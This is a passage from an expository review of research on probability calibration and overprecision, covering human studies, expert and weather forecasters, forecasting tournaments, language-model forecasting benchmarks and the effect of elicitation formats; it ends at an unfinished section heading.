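Most of Alpert and Raiffa's respondents were students at Harvard Business School, and all knew the basics of decision analysis. They gave five fractiles for each of a series of unknown quantities, as our respondent did for the population of a city. The surprise rate is the share of true values that fall outside the 0.01 and 0.99 fractiles. *New and Old Biases in Subjective Probability Distributions* (Fujii, Seaver and Edwards, 1977) reports that this rate was 42.6%, when it would have been about 2% if the respondents had been well calibrated.

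Lichtenstein and colleagues give a surprise rate of 46% for the students in the first experiment who stated those two fractiles. Others in that experiment stated the 0.001 and 0.999 fractiles, which should miss one value in 500, and their surprise rate was 40%. The rate was 47% for students who gave the smallest and largest possible values, and 38% for those who gave "astonishingly" low and high ones. The students seem to have stated the same rough idea of an extreme value whichever of these questions they got.

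Alpert and Raiffa then tried training. Three more groups gave distributions for ten quantities and received a detailed report on their results, with the advice to "Spread Those Extreme Fractiles!" They then gave distributions for ten new quantities.

| | True values between the quartiles (ideal 50%) | True values outside the extreme fractiles (ideal 2%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two business school groups, before | 33% | 39% |
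| The same groups, after | 44% | 23% |
| Group with students from other departments, before | 36% | 21% |
| The same group, after | 43% | 9% |

The training clearly helped, but even in the best group, the true value fell outside the students' ranges more than four times as often as it should have. The students may also have improved just by widening every range, without getting better at telling which quantities they knew well.

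Their distributions were also too narrow in the middle, though less so than in the tails. If we assume bell-shaped distributions, the untrained business students' quartiles were about 1.6 times too close together, and their extreme fractiles about 2.7 times. After training, the factors were about 1.2 and 1.9. Multiplying every range by the same number would therefore not have corrected both.

Overprecision means stating ranges that are too narrow for one's knowledge. In the experiments that Lichtenstein and colleagues reviewed, between 20% and 50% of true values typically fell outside ranges meant to miss 2%. Some of these misses may occur because the ranges are in the wrong place. Fujii and colleagues asked 66 students about percentages and found that their distributions were shifted towards 50%, which accounted for a considerable number of the misses. If a student's median is around 80%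 and the true figure is 97%, her range will miss it unless it is very wide. But she would have given a wider range if she had known how far off her median might be.

People's overprecision also varies with what they are estimating. In an experiment by Pitz, students divided the possible values of each quantity into three parts that they considered equally likely, so the middle part should have contained the true value about a third of the time. It did so for 23% of countries' populations, 27% of the heights of well-known buildings and 47% of the ages of famous people, which means that their ranges for the ages were too wide.

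### Harder questions, more overconfidence

Experimenters usually study single probabilities by asking questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. The respondent picks an answer and states a probability between 0.5 and 1 that she is right. In a 1973 experiment by Hazard and Peterson, 40 members of the US armed forces answered 50 such questions and were substantially overconfident. Employees of a research institute in Oregon and British undergraduates later gave very similar results.

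Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1977), in *Behavioral Decision Theory*, report that people who stated odds on their own answers were often certain of wrong ones. These respondents seem to have meant the odds they stated, since they trusted them enough to join a gambling game that severely penalized overconfidence.

Overconfidence depends heavily on how hard the questions are. In two nearly impossible tasks, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff asked people to tell whether European or Asian children had drawn some sketches and to predict from charts whether stocks would rise or fall. People were right 53% of the time on the sketches and 47% on the stocks, and they were right no more often when they were more confident. On easy questions, people tend to be underconfident. Across 16 of the researchers' experiments and parts of experiments, the share of right answers ranged from 43% to 92%, while the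 average stated probability ranged only from 0.65 to 0.86. The correlation between the two was 0.91, so people did notice when questions were harder but didn't adjust their confidence enough.

Oskamp found the same pattern in 1962 among undergraduates, trainees and experienced clinical psychologists. They judged from personality test results whether hospital patients had been admitted for psychiatric or medical reasons. All three groups were overconfident in general, but on the easy cases they were right 87% of the time and their average confidence was only 83%.

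Specialist knowledge doesn't seem to improve calibration beyond making the questions easier. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave psychology graduate students 50 questions about psychology and 50 about other subjects. The students got 76% right on both sets and were no better calibrated on their own subject.

### Trick questions and random error

The psychologists Gerd Gigerenzer and Peter Juslin argued that much of this overconfidence came from the way experimenters chose their questions. People answer many questions using rules of thumb that usually work, such as that a city with a famous football team is larger than one without. Suppose this rule is right for 80% of all pairs of cities, and a respondent who relies on it gives her answers a probability of 80%. She is well calibrated for cities in general. But if the experimenter picks a quarter of his questions because their answers are surprising,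 and the rule fails on all of those, she will be right only 60% of the time, even if he picks the rest at random.

Lichtenstein and colleagues had already warned about such "deceptive" questions, such as whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. To test the effect of these questions, Gigerenzer and his colleagues instead asked about randomly chosen pairs of large German cities, and the overconfidence largely disappeared.

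Questions about the future offer a similar test, since nobody can pick them for their surprising answers when the answers aren't yet known. Fischhoff and Beyth asked 150 Israeli students for the probabilities of 15 possible outcomes of President Nixon's trips to China and Russia, such as a meeting with Mao. The students had no training and weren't experts on foreign affairs, but their 1,921 answers were fairly well calibrated, except at 0, 1 and around 0.7.

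The choice of questions could also explain part of the difficulty effect. If we call questions hard because many people got them wrong, we will tend to find people overconfident about them, partly because of bad luck and partly because tricky questions end up in the hard group. To rule out luck, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff made one test from questions that earlier respondents had found hard and another from questions they had found easy, then gave the tests to new people. The results hardly changed. Tricky questions could still explain part of the effect, because questions that mislead one group will probably mislead the next.

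Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu proposed random error as another possible explanation. Suppose a respondent has perfectly calibrated beliefs of 0.6 about 40 statements and 0.8 about another 40. When she states a belief as a number, she is correct half the time, 0.2 too high a quarter of the time, and 0.2 too low a quarter of the time.

| She says | Number of statements | Number that are true | Share true |
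| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 30 | 20 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 30 | 22 | 73% |
| 1.0 | 10 | 8 | 80% |

A forecaster whose errors have no bias in either direction still looks overconfident when she gives high probabilities and too doubtful when she gives low ones. When she says 1.0, her estimate is always too high. Erev and colleagues showed that the same judgements can look overconfident when grouped by stated probability and underconfident when grouped by how often the events happen.

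One way to check for this is to compare averages. Our respondent's errors cancel out, so her average stated probability of 0.7 matches the 70% of statements that are true. Oskamp's undergraduates had an average confidence of 0.78 in their first session but were right only 70% of the time, which unbiased errors of this kind can't explain. The check is less reliable when people choose an answer and then give a probability of at least 0.5. Someone who has no idea can then only err upwards, so random error alone can raise average confidence above accuracy. Wright, Bolger and Rowe (2009), in *Expert Judgement of Probability and Risk*, conclude from the later literature that random error explains much, but not all, of the observed miscalibration.

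Both criticisms carry more weight for two-answer quizzes than for ranges. In July 1970, Brown (1973, *An Experiment in Probabilistic Forecasting*) asked 31 students at the University of California, Los Angeles, to forecast economic, political and military quantities for December. Nobody knew the answers yet, so he could not have picked questions for their surprising answers. He also gave the students past figures, such as the consumer price index for every quarter since 1962. Yet 42% of the true values fell outside the range between their 0.01 and 0.99 fractiles. For 11 of the 14 quantities, a range from the lowest to the highest past figure would have contained the true value. The exact percentage is less certain than several hundred answers would suggest, because all the students forecast the same 14 outcomes over the same six months, but trick questions are unlikely to explain such a high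 rate.

### Do experts do better?

Brown's students were amateurs. Wright and colleagues found that experts' calibration varies greatly between fields. Researchers have reported good calibration among interest-rate forecasters, bridge players and people who bet on horses, and poor calibration among clinical psychologists and maize judges.

Wright and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to whether experts can learn from their mistakes. A bridge player finds out within minutes whether she made her contract. Many other experts get their feedback late or never, or can't interpret it because their own actions influenced the outcome. Their example is a waiter who gives poor service to customers he expects to tip badly. When they do tip badly, he concludes that he is a good judge of customers. Savage's undrilled well is a more extreme case of the same problem.

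Experience doesn't help people who pay no attention to the outcomes. Blackjack dealers see thousands of hands a week, but Wagenaar and Keren found that the dealers judged the frequency of certain hands no better than other people did. They suggested that the dealers weren't motivated to pay attention to how the hands turned out.

More information can improve calibration even when practice doesn't. Pickhardt and Wallace had 32 graduate students run a simulated factory and forecast events one, two or three simulated days ahead. The surprise rate, which should have been 2%, was 32% for forecasts three days ahead, 24% for two days and 7% for one day. The surprise rate didn't improve over the 17 days of the simulation.

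One expert forecast attendance for 175 films at two local cinemas. The forecasts did fairly well at the extremes, as only 5% of the actual figures were so high or low that the expert had considered them astonishing. But only 37% fell between the expert's quartiles, where 50% should have. The expert was told the true attendance throughout more than a year of forecasting, but improved only in the first few days.

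Some experts are too cautious. According to *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel and Barnes found in 2014 that intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts were underconfident and would have been more accurate with more extreme probabilities. Correcting every expert for overconfidence would therefore be a mistake.

### Forecasters who learn the outcome every day

Weather forecasters have the best record of any profession in this literature, and they have nearly ideal conditions for learning. They forecast the same kinds of event every day, soon learn what happened and can't affect the weather. Wright and colleagues add that forecasters have a lot of information, including statistical forecasts, and plenty of practice expressing uncertainty as numbers.

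They weren't always so good. The forecasters in Brier's paper greatly overstated the chance of rain, and so did eight professional forecasters from Salt Lake City in a 1951 study. Lichtenstein and colleagues suggest that this was a natural way to avoid complaints, because people mind getting wet more than carrying an umbrella they don't need.

By the late 1960s, when US forecasters had begun giving the public probabilities of rain, the errors were much smaller. The Weather Bureau collected forecasts nationwide between April 1967 and March 1968. A quarter of these data, which resembled the rest, contained more than 16,800 forecasts for each forecast period. The stated probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by an average of 0.03 for the first period after the forecast and 0.05 for the third. Allan Murphy credited the improvement to the forecasters' growing experience with probabilities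 and to their making these forecasts in their ordinary work, not in an experiment.

Whether forecasts appear well calibrated can depend on how the scorer defines the event. Forecasters in Hartford, Connecticut, had not made clear whether "precipitation" included traces too small to measure. Their six-hour forecasts were well calibrated if traces counted and too high if they didn't. Their twelve-hour forecasts were well calibrated if traces didn't count and too low if they did.

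Forecasters can also do well with ranges. Murphy and Winkler asked some forecasters for fractiles of the next day's highest temperature. In the larger of two experiments, 54% of the temperatures fell between the quartiles, close to the ideal 50%, and 21% fell outside a range meant to exclude 25%. But this skill may not extend far beyond familiar tasks. Staël von Holstein asked 28 people, whom Lichtenstein and colleagues count as weather forecasters, about temperatures up to five days ahead and total rainfall over five days. Only 27% of the true values fell between the quartiles of their combined distributions, and 30% fell outside the range meant to exclude 2%.

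Better instruments and statistical methods could also explain the forecasters' improvement, so experiments with control groups are better evidence that practice helps. In 1958, Adams and Adams had people judge whether pairs of words were synonyms, antonyms or unrelated, and state their confidence. They showed 14 people their calibration after each of five sessions. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell by 48% in this group, but rose by 36% among six people who saw only a tally of their own answers. The control group was small, but 13 of the 14 trained people improved.

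In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) also found that training improved calibration, and that three sessions produced the same pattern as a longer course. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks but not to two others. About a third of participants used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training.

Training is difficult partly because feedback is noisy. Lichtenstein and colleagues simulated a person who says 0.2 when she should say 0.35, and 0.8 when she should say 0.7. On a 100-question test, she could have up to a 50% chance of appearing perfectly calibrated. A teacher relying on one such test may tell her that she has nothing to correct, or even that her errors run in the opposite direction. Feedback on calibration alone also tempts people to state the base rate every time, so Lichtenstein and colleagues recommended showing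 them their resolution as well.

### The geopolitical tournaments

Forecasters get much less practice with political questions than with the weather, because political questions are more varied and take longer to resolve. In the 2011 to 2015 tournament that Merkle and Hartman analysed, teams gave probabilities for hundreds of events, such as whether a violent incident in the South China Sea would kill at least one person. Most of the events were between a month and a year away, and the organisers scored the forecasts on Brier's original scale from 0 to 2. A team led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers recruited thousands of volunteers and won.

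Mellers, Ungar and colleagues also ran experiments on their own forecasters. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* reports that three things improved accuracy: training in probability, working in teams, and grouping the best performers into elite teams. The training taught people to start from the frequency of similar events and to average several estimates. All three improved both calibration and resolution, so the gains didn't come only from forecasters becoming less confident.

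*Developing expert political judgment* reports that, over four years, a training course of less than an hour improved Brier scores by 6% to 11% compared with a control group. If the control group had scored 0.40, the trained group would have scored between 0.356 and 0.376. That is a useful gain for so little training, but most of the error remains. Practice also helped, and its effect was largely separate from that of training.

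The members of the elite teams became known as superforecasters. Their record shows that some people can forecast politics well, but it is weaker evidence of what practice would do for everyone else, because the organisers chose them for having already forecast well.

Large groups of forecasters can also be well calibrated without any special selection. *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (EconoTimes, October 2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four forecasting platforms. The collective forecasts generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

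### Language models as forecasters

Superforecasters are now the usual standard for judging language models. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly asks models about future events for its benchmark, ForecastBench. Some questions come from prediction platforms and the rest from data series such as share prices. Because models and people have answered different questions, the institute adjusts their Brier scores for the difficulty of the questions.

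Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in October 2024, scored 0.117 on the scale from 0 to 1, and a version of Grok 4.20 tested a year later scored 0.102. The superforecasters were then still 0.017 ahead of the best models, according to *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* by the Forecasting Research Institute. The institute extrapolated the trend and expected the models to catch up in November 2026.

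They caught up sooner. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The leading one, from Cassi AI, searches for recent information and combines the forecasts of several models. It ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on the questions from prediction platforms, which often require judgement about one-off events.

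ForecastBench now publishes its results as a Brier Index, which Epoch AI describes as running from 0% to 100%, with 50% for an uninformed guess. The index is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a Brier score of 0.25 becomes 50%. *The copier line*, a reanalysis of data from August 2026, converts the superforecasters' index of 75.6% on platform questions to an adjusted Brier score of 0.060.

In that comparison, only 57 of the superforecasters' platform questions had been resolved, against 521 of the other kind. By the rule for separating two forecasters, 57 evenly balanced questions are enough to reliably identify the worse one only if that forecaster's probabilities are off by about 0.37 or more, even when both have answered every question. The failure to find a difference is therefore weak evidence that there is none.

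The superforecasters also made their forecasts in 2024. In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, the company that employs them, objected that the institute was comparing systems that keep improving with a fixed record. The comparison relies on the adjustment for difficulty, and the results may be sensitive to it. In spring 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* put the superforecasters' score on platform questions at about 0.039 and the best AI system's at 0.059. By August the superforecasters' score was 0.060, though they had made no new forecasts. The institute acknowledges that its extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

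A live contest avoids this problem. The forecasting platform Metaculus has ten professional forecasters answer the same questions as AI systems, and hides their answers from the machines. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the latest scores, which aren't Brier scores but measure how far the combined forecast of the ten best AI systems was ahead of the professionals' or behind it:

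| Season | AI team's score against the professionals |
| --- | --- |
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The summer difference is far too small to be statistically significant. Four of the ten professionals individually beat every AI system. A team of all 274 systems scored −12.08, so combining more systems didn't help.

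Developers can also use the Brier score to train a model, as *AlphaBet* does. If a model earns 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the confidence it states makes no difference to its reward, so training gives it no reason to state that confidence accurately. Suppose the developer subtracts a Brier penalty for the stated confidence *r*. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

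*p* − [(*r* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)] = *p*² − (*r* − *p*)²

This is twice the expected gain from Savage's price list. It is greatest when the model gives the answer most likely to be right and states its probability accurately. A reward based on the Brier penalty alone would be a mistake if the model could choose its own answer, because it could earn a perfect score by giving an answer that was certainly wrong and stating a confidence of 0. Similarly, a geologist paid by Brier's score does best to recommend the dry well.

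The formula shows what the reward encourages on the training questions. It doesn't guarantee good calibration on other kinds of question, and training people had the same weakness.

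## Does the way of asking change the answer?

To elicit the same distribution, a questioner can fix a probability and ask for a value, as Alpert and Raiffa did with their fractiles, or fix a value and ask for its probability. The respondent who put the 0.99 fractile for her city's population at 3,000,000 should also say 0.01 when asked for the probability that more than 3,000,000 people live there. In experiments, the two methods produce answers different enough to change the conclusion about how overprecise people are.

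### Naming a value or naming the odds

Fujii and colleagues compared the two methods using percentages from almanacs, such as the share of US presidents who had been lawyers (62%). Some of their 66 undergraduates named percentages to match fixed odds. For example, they gave the 0.75 fractile, the percentage at which they put the odds at 3 to 1 that the true figure was lower. The others saw five percentages for each question, the true one and four random ones, and stated their odds that the true figure was above or below each.

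Every question also had a reversed version. Some students estimated the share of French television time taken up by programmes made in France, and others estimated the share taken up by everything else. Comparing the two versions helps to separate three biases. Suppose the true figures are 20% and 80%. A pull towards 50% that is equally strong from both sides might turn them into 30% and 70%, which still add up to 100%. A habit of guessing low might turn them into 15% and 75%, which add up to only 90%. Ranges that are too narrow would not change the medians, but the true figures would fall outside the ranges more often than they should.

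For French television, the students who named values had medians of 51% and 32%, when the true figures were 95% and 5%. Both medians were much too close to 50%, and they added up to only 83%. Among these students, the paired answers added up to less than 100% at all five odds levels on 14 of the 18 usable questions, and to more than 100% at all five levels on none. Among the students who stated odds, the paired answers added up to less than 100% on five questions and more than 100% on three, with no consistent direction on the other ten.

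Fujii and colleagues suggested asking both ways and combining the answers, which would cancel a habit of guessing low. The 32% for other programmes implies 68% for French ones, and the average of 51% and 68% is about 60%. That is still far below 95%, because averaging doesn't remove the pull towards 50%. Both methods showed this pull: true figures below 50% were lower than the students' medians between 62% and 72% of the time, and true figures above 50% were higher than their medians between 67% and 77% of the time. Without the pull, all these rates would have been about 50%.

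The methods differed most in the tails. In the table, the two figures in a cell are for the original questions and their twins.

| True values falling | Ideal | Students naming values | Students stating odds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outside the extreme fractiles, all questions | 2% | about 33% for both | 4%, 6% |
| – true figure between 40% and 60% | 2% | 29%, 30% | 7%, 4% |
| – true figure below 10% or above 90% | 2% | 59%, 65% | 5%, 4% |
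| Between the quartiles, all questions | 50% | 35%, 35% | 32%, 26% |
| – true figure between 40% and 60% | 50% | 52%, 52% | 34%, 33% |
| – true figure below 10% or above 90% | 50% | 17%, 10% | 29%, 25% |

The surprise rate for students who named values was about twice as high when the true figure was near 0 or 100% as when it was near 50%. The pull towards 50% can explain that difference, but not why the rate was about 30% even for figures near 50%. Stating odds nearly eliminated surprises, but it did no better on the middle half of the distribution and slightly worse overall.

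Fujii and colleagues thought that students avoided extreme answers both when naming values and when stating odds. In their view, students naming values avoided percentages near 0 and 100, which brought the 0.01 and 0.99 fractiles too close together. When students state odds, a true value counts as a surprise only if they gave odds of at least 99 to 1 against it, and few students gave such extreme odds about anything.

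If this is right, the low surprise rate is poor evidence that the students understood their own uncertainty, because someone who never states odds beyond 50 to 1 will have no surprises, however little she knows.

The same kind of explanation applies to the middle of the distribution. Students rarely gave odds between 1 to 1 and 2 to 1. Whole-number odds jump from 1 to 1 (a probability of 0.5) to 2 to 1 (0.67), so a student who believes the probability is 0.6 has to think of 3 to 2. A true value counts as lying between the quartiles only if the student's odds there are 3 to 1 or less, so a student who skips the small odds will tend to put it outside the quartiles. Fujii and colleagues suggested training people to use fractional odds, or asking for probabilities instead.

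The distributions also differed in shape. Those from named values were nearly flat on 16 of the 18 questions, while those from odds were nearly always denser in the middle. Fujii and colleagues wondered whether a wide, flat distribution could "really be called tight", however often it missed the true value.

### More formats, and some reversals

Seaver, von Winterfeldt and Edwards had tried five formats in 1975, with seven to nine students in each group and 20 quantities per student. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the results:

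| What the student gave | Between the quartiles (ideal 50%) | Outside the extreme fractiles (ideal 2%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Values for fixed probabilities | 42% | 34% |
| Values for fixed odds | 53% | 24% |
| Probabilities for fixed values | 57% | 5% |
| Odds for fixed values | 47% | 5% |
| Odds for fixed values, on a logarithmic scale | 31% | 20% |

The last two groups answered the same question, but the surprise rate was four times as high on the logarithmic scale. That scale spaces 1 to 1, 10 to 1 and 100 to 1 equally, so large odds may look less extreme. The result would fit the idea that reluctance to state large odds lowers the surprise rate, though the groups were tiny.

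In *Research on the Technology of Inference and Decision*, Edwards, John and Stillwell report related experiments in which people judged how strongly evidence favoured one hypothesis over another. Logarithmic scales made their answers more accurate, although such a scale apparently made answers worse in a different task. People also gave more extreme answers when the ends of the scale were more extreme.

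In Murphy and Winkler's temperature experiments, the five weather forecasters who named fractiles were better calibrated than the four who gave probabilities for fixed ranges. Pitz found the more usual opposite result with 44 college students, as did Seaver. Nine forecasters are too few to settle the matter, but people who practise a task every day may depend less on the format that suits beginners.

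Practice can also change which format works best. Schaefer and Borcherding asked 22 students to express their knowledge of a proportion as an imaginary sample. Someone who thinks a proportion is about 30% might say "3 out of 10" if she is unsure and "300 out of 1,000" if she is confident. The students found this difficult, and in the first session half of the true values were surprises, more than with fractiles. After four sessions with extensive feedback, the rate had fallen to 6%, lower than with fractiles.

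Even two ways of asking for values can give different results. Barclay and Peterson had 70 students at the Defense Intelligence School divide the possible values into three equally likely parts, and the middle part contained 29% of the true values, close to the ideal of one third. The same students named their most likely value and the points on either side that seemed half as likely. For most distributions, about 75% of the probability lies between those points, but only 39% of the true values fell there.

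Asking people to check their answers can backfire too. Hession and McCarthy urged 37 graduate students to make sure the range between their quartiles held half of their probability. Most who changed their answers made the range narrower, though it was probably too narrow already.

All these comparisons test formats against what turned out to be true, so the errors could lie in people's beliefs or only in their reports. Edwards and colleagues describe an experiment that controlled the evidence people saw. People looked at 26 pick-up sticks, each painted partly yellow and partly blue, with the yellow lengths following one of three patterns. They then described the population the sticks came from by naming fractiles, giving probabilities for fixed lengths or drawing a curve. Fractiles matched the sticks worst for all three patterns, and which of the other two methods did better depended on the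 pattern. Edwards and colleagues concluded that the simplest way to get someone's distribution is to "just ask him to draw it". That advice may not carry over to harder subjects, such as the population of a half-remembered city, because people had just seen the sticks.

Asking people which of two events is more likely avoids asking them for numbers. In a study by Slovic and colleagues, over 80% of people generally picked the more likely event when it was more than twice as likely as the other. Edwards and colleagues hoped to obtain small probabilities by having people place an event within a list of others whose probabilities were known. With 120 participants, the correlation between the resulting probabilities and the true ones averaged only 0.13. Placing an event exactly requires comparing events of nearly equal probability, which people do badly.

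### Producing a range and judging one

*Naïve Sampling and Format Dependence in Subjective Probability Calibration* (Hansson, Juslin and Winman, 2003) compared two ways of asking 40 students about the populations of randomly chosen countries. Twenty students produced 120 ranges each, at confidence levels of 50%, 75% and 100%. For example, a student might give a range that she was 75% sure contained the population of Burma. The other twenty judged how likely the same ranges were to be right. On average the judges' probabilities were only about 0.1 too high, and the producers were significantly more overconfident. When the judges later produced ranges of their own, they were about as overconfident as the first group.

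Hansson and colleagues explain this without assuming any bias in how people remember. A respondent who doesn't know Burma's population might recall the populations of three other Asian countries and give the smallest and largest as a range she is certain of. If the countries come to mind at random, Burma has a 1/4 chance of being the smallest of the four and a 1/4 chance of being the largest, so it falls outside her range with probability 1/2. With *n* recalled countries, the probability is 2/(*n* + 1), which is still 1/4 when *n* is 7.

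Ranges meant to contain the true value half the time have the same problem. A small sample usually varies less than the population it comes from, and its centre usually differs from the population's. In Hansson and colleagues' simulation, 50% ranges based on four recalled values contained the true value only 34% of the time.

A judge who also recalls a few countries can count how many of them fall inside the range. If two out of four do, she says 50%. Her estimate may be far off for any one range, but over many ranges the errors mostly cancel. This works only if she recalls different countries from the person who produced the range. If both recalled the same ones, she would share that person's overconfidence. Hansson and colleagues suggest that some overlap could explain the judges' remaining bias.

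In *Subjective Probability Intervals* (2004), Winman, Hansson and Juslin reported two more experiments, in which having people judge ranges instead of producing them almost eliminated overconfidence. They also used judging to obtain ranges. The questioner chooses a confidence level, such as 90%, and shows the respondent a range. If she gives it a probability above 90%, he shows her a narrower one, and if she gives it less, he shows her a wider one, until she says 90%. The final ranges were less overprecise than those people produced directly. But Haran, Moore and Morewedge reported in *A simple remedy for overprecision in judgment* (2010) that people went back to narrow ranges as soon as they had to produce their own.

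### One range, two bounds or a histogram

A smaller change is to ask for the two ends of a range separately. In *Overconfidence in Interval Estimates*, Soll and Klayman (2004) compared asking for a single 80% range with asking separately for a number that the truth had a 90% chance of exceeding and a number that it had a 90% chance of falling below. By definition, these two bounds form the same 80% range. A post co-written by Mandelkern reports that the single ranges contained 39% of the true values and the separate bounds contained 57%. According to *Effect of confidence interval construction on judgment accuracy* (2020), Soll and Klayman's explanation is that people draw on more evidence when they have to make two estimates.

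Soll and Klayman also showed that some overconfidence can come from people setting their ranges inconsistently. Suppose a respondent's uncertainty follows a bell curve and her 80% ranges have the right width on average, but half are 50% too narrow and half are 50% too wide. The narrow ones will contain the truth about 48% of the time and the wide ones about 95%, for an average of 71% instead of 80%. Widening a range raises the hit rate less than narrowing it by the same amount lowers it, because values far from the centre are less likely. The main cause of overconfidence, however, was that ranges were systematically too narrow, sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been.

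The psychologist Jon Baron, quoted in *An idea for getting approximately calibrated 50 subjective probability ranges* (2025), does not expect any mathematical correction for such ranges to work consistently, but thinks "some psychological manipulations might help a lot". Haran and colleagues tested one candidate. They divided all possible values into bins and had people give each bin a probability, with the total fixed at 100%. From the resulting histogram, they calculated the narrowest 90% range.

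In their first experiment, 103 people from Pittsburgh predicted the city's high temperature a month ahead in three formats. The 90% ranges from histograms contained the true temperature 88% of the time. Single ranges and separate bounds each contained it 74% of the time, so the experiment didn't reproduce the advantage Soll and Klayman found for separate bounds. In a second experiment, different people used each format to predict the temperature in Washington. Ranges from histograms contained the true temperature 74% of the time, compared with 29% for single ranges.

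Those percentages are less informative than they look, because everyone in an experiment was predicting nearly the same temperature. The bins may also have hinted at that temperature. In the Washington experiment they ran from −15°F to 84°F for some people and from −65°F to 134°F for others, so both sets were centered on 34.5°F. The actual temperatures were between 31°F and 40°F. A respondent who knew nothing about the weather and spread her probability evenly over the bins would have had a 90% range that contained the answer. The histograms' midpoints were no closer to the truth than those of ordinary ranges, so the bins don't seem to have improved people's best guesses. But because the bins were centered near the answer, a wider range was more likely to contain it.

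Haran and colleagues' third experiment included true values nearer the ends of the list, and histograms again reduced overprecision. People who had filled in a histogram also considered a broader range of values when they later gave ordinary ranges, unlike those who had only judged ranges.

### Splitting a category in two

The questioner has to choose the bins, and this choice can change the answers. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, showed that people's probabilities shift towards equal shares across the listed categories, an effect they called partition dependence. They suggest that people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know.

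In a simple version of this idea, a respondent who believes that a category has probability *p* states a weighted average of *p* and 1/*n*, where *n* is the number of categories. Take the respondent who gave five fractiles for a city, and suppose that equal shares get a weight of 0.4 and her beliefs a weight of 0.6. With three categories, she gives a population above 1,100,000 a probability of 0.4 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 0.28. Now the questioner splits that category at three million:

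| Population | Her belief | Stated, three categories | Stated, four categories |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Below 600,000 | 0.25 | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 600,000 to 1,100,000 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| 1,100,000 to 3,000,000 | 0.24 | 0.28 for both together | 0.24 |
| Above 3,000,000 | 0.01 | | 0.11 |

The split raises her stated probability that the population is above 1,100,000 from 0.28 to 0.35, though she has learned nothing. Her stated probability that it is above three million is also about ten times what she believes.

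Fox and Clemen found partition dependence both for separate events and for quantities cut into ranges. It was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found a related effect in 1978, when they gave people a list of reasons a car might fail to start and asked how likely each was. When the list left out major causes, people should have moved all of the probability of those causes to "all other problems", but they moved only a small part of it. An engineer who forgets to list a cause of failure may therefore get an estimate that barely accounts for it.

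Partition dependence could be one reason why histograms reduce overprecision, since a list with many extreme bins leads people to put more probability in the tails. The Washington experiment partly tested this with two groups that had 10-degree bins, where one group's list covered twice the range and so had twice as many bins. Their 90% ranges were 33.4 and 33.5 degrees wide, so adding bins for absurd temperatures made practically no difference, perhaps because people readily gave those bins a probability of zero. Bin size did matter, since the width of the ranges differed between the groups with 5-degree and 20-degree bins.

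### Anchors and the order of questions

Anchoring is the tendency of an estimate to stay close to a number the respondent has just considered. In *Judgment Under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) argued that people judge uncertain quantities with a few rules of thumb, including anchoring. In their demonstration, people saw a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25% among those who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65.

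Anchoring could explain why asking for fractiles and asking for probabilities give such different results. Someone asked for fractiles starts from her best guess and moves too little in either direction, so her range is too narrow. If the questioner supplies the value, she may start from a probability of 0.5 and again move too little, which would make her underconfident. Lichtenstein and colleagues describe this account but note that people were still overconfident when Pitz supplied single values, so 0.5 can't have been their anchor.

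Pitz suspected that the best guess has too much influence even after people have stated their distribution. He had six people divide the possible values of each quantity into three ranges they considered equally likely, and a few days later he let them bet on the ranges. They should have been indifferent, but they strongly preferred the middle range. They bet as if they were even more confident in their best guesses than their distributions implied, and those distributions were already too narrow.

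The order of the questions also matters. When Selvidge asked for the median and quartiles before the extreme fractiles, 8% of true values were surprises, compared with 16% when she reversed the order. People who have already written down their quartiles may place the extremes further out, whereas those who start with the extremes have only their best guess to adjust from.

How well anchoring replicates depends on where the anchor comes from. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) tested more than 6,000 people in 36 samples. Some were told that Chicago had more than 200,000 inhabitants and others that it had fewer than five million, and then all of them estimated the number. This and three similar questions produced even larger effects than the original study. Arbitrary anchors have replicated less well. *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer* (Maniadis, Tufano and List,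 2014) repeated an experiment in which a random price had strongly affected how much people wanted to be paid for listening to an unpleasant noise, and found a much weaker effect. *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers' Price Estimations?* (Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo, 2020) found little sign that numbers people happen to see affect their estimates.

The main risk for a questioner therefore comes from the numbers in his own questions, which he can't avoid if he asks for the probabilities of fixed values. In Fujii and colleagues' experiment, four of the five percentages on each list were random numbers between 1 and 99, which average about 50. These numbers may have helped pull answers towards the middle among students who stated odds.

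### Fifty-fifty and other round numbers

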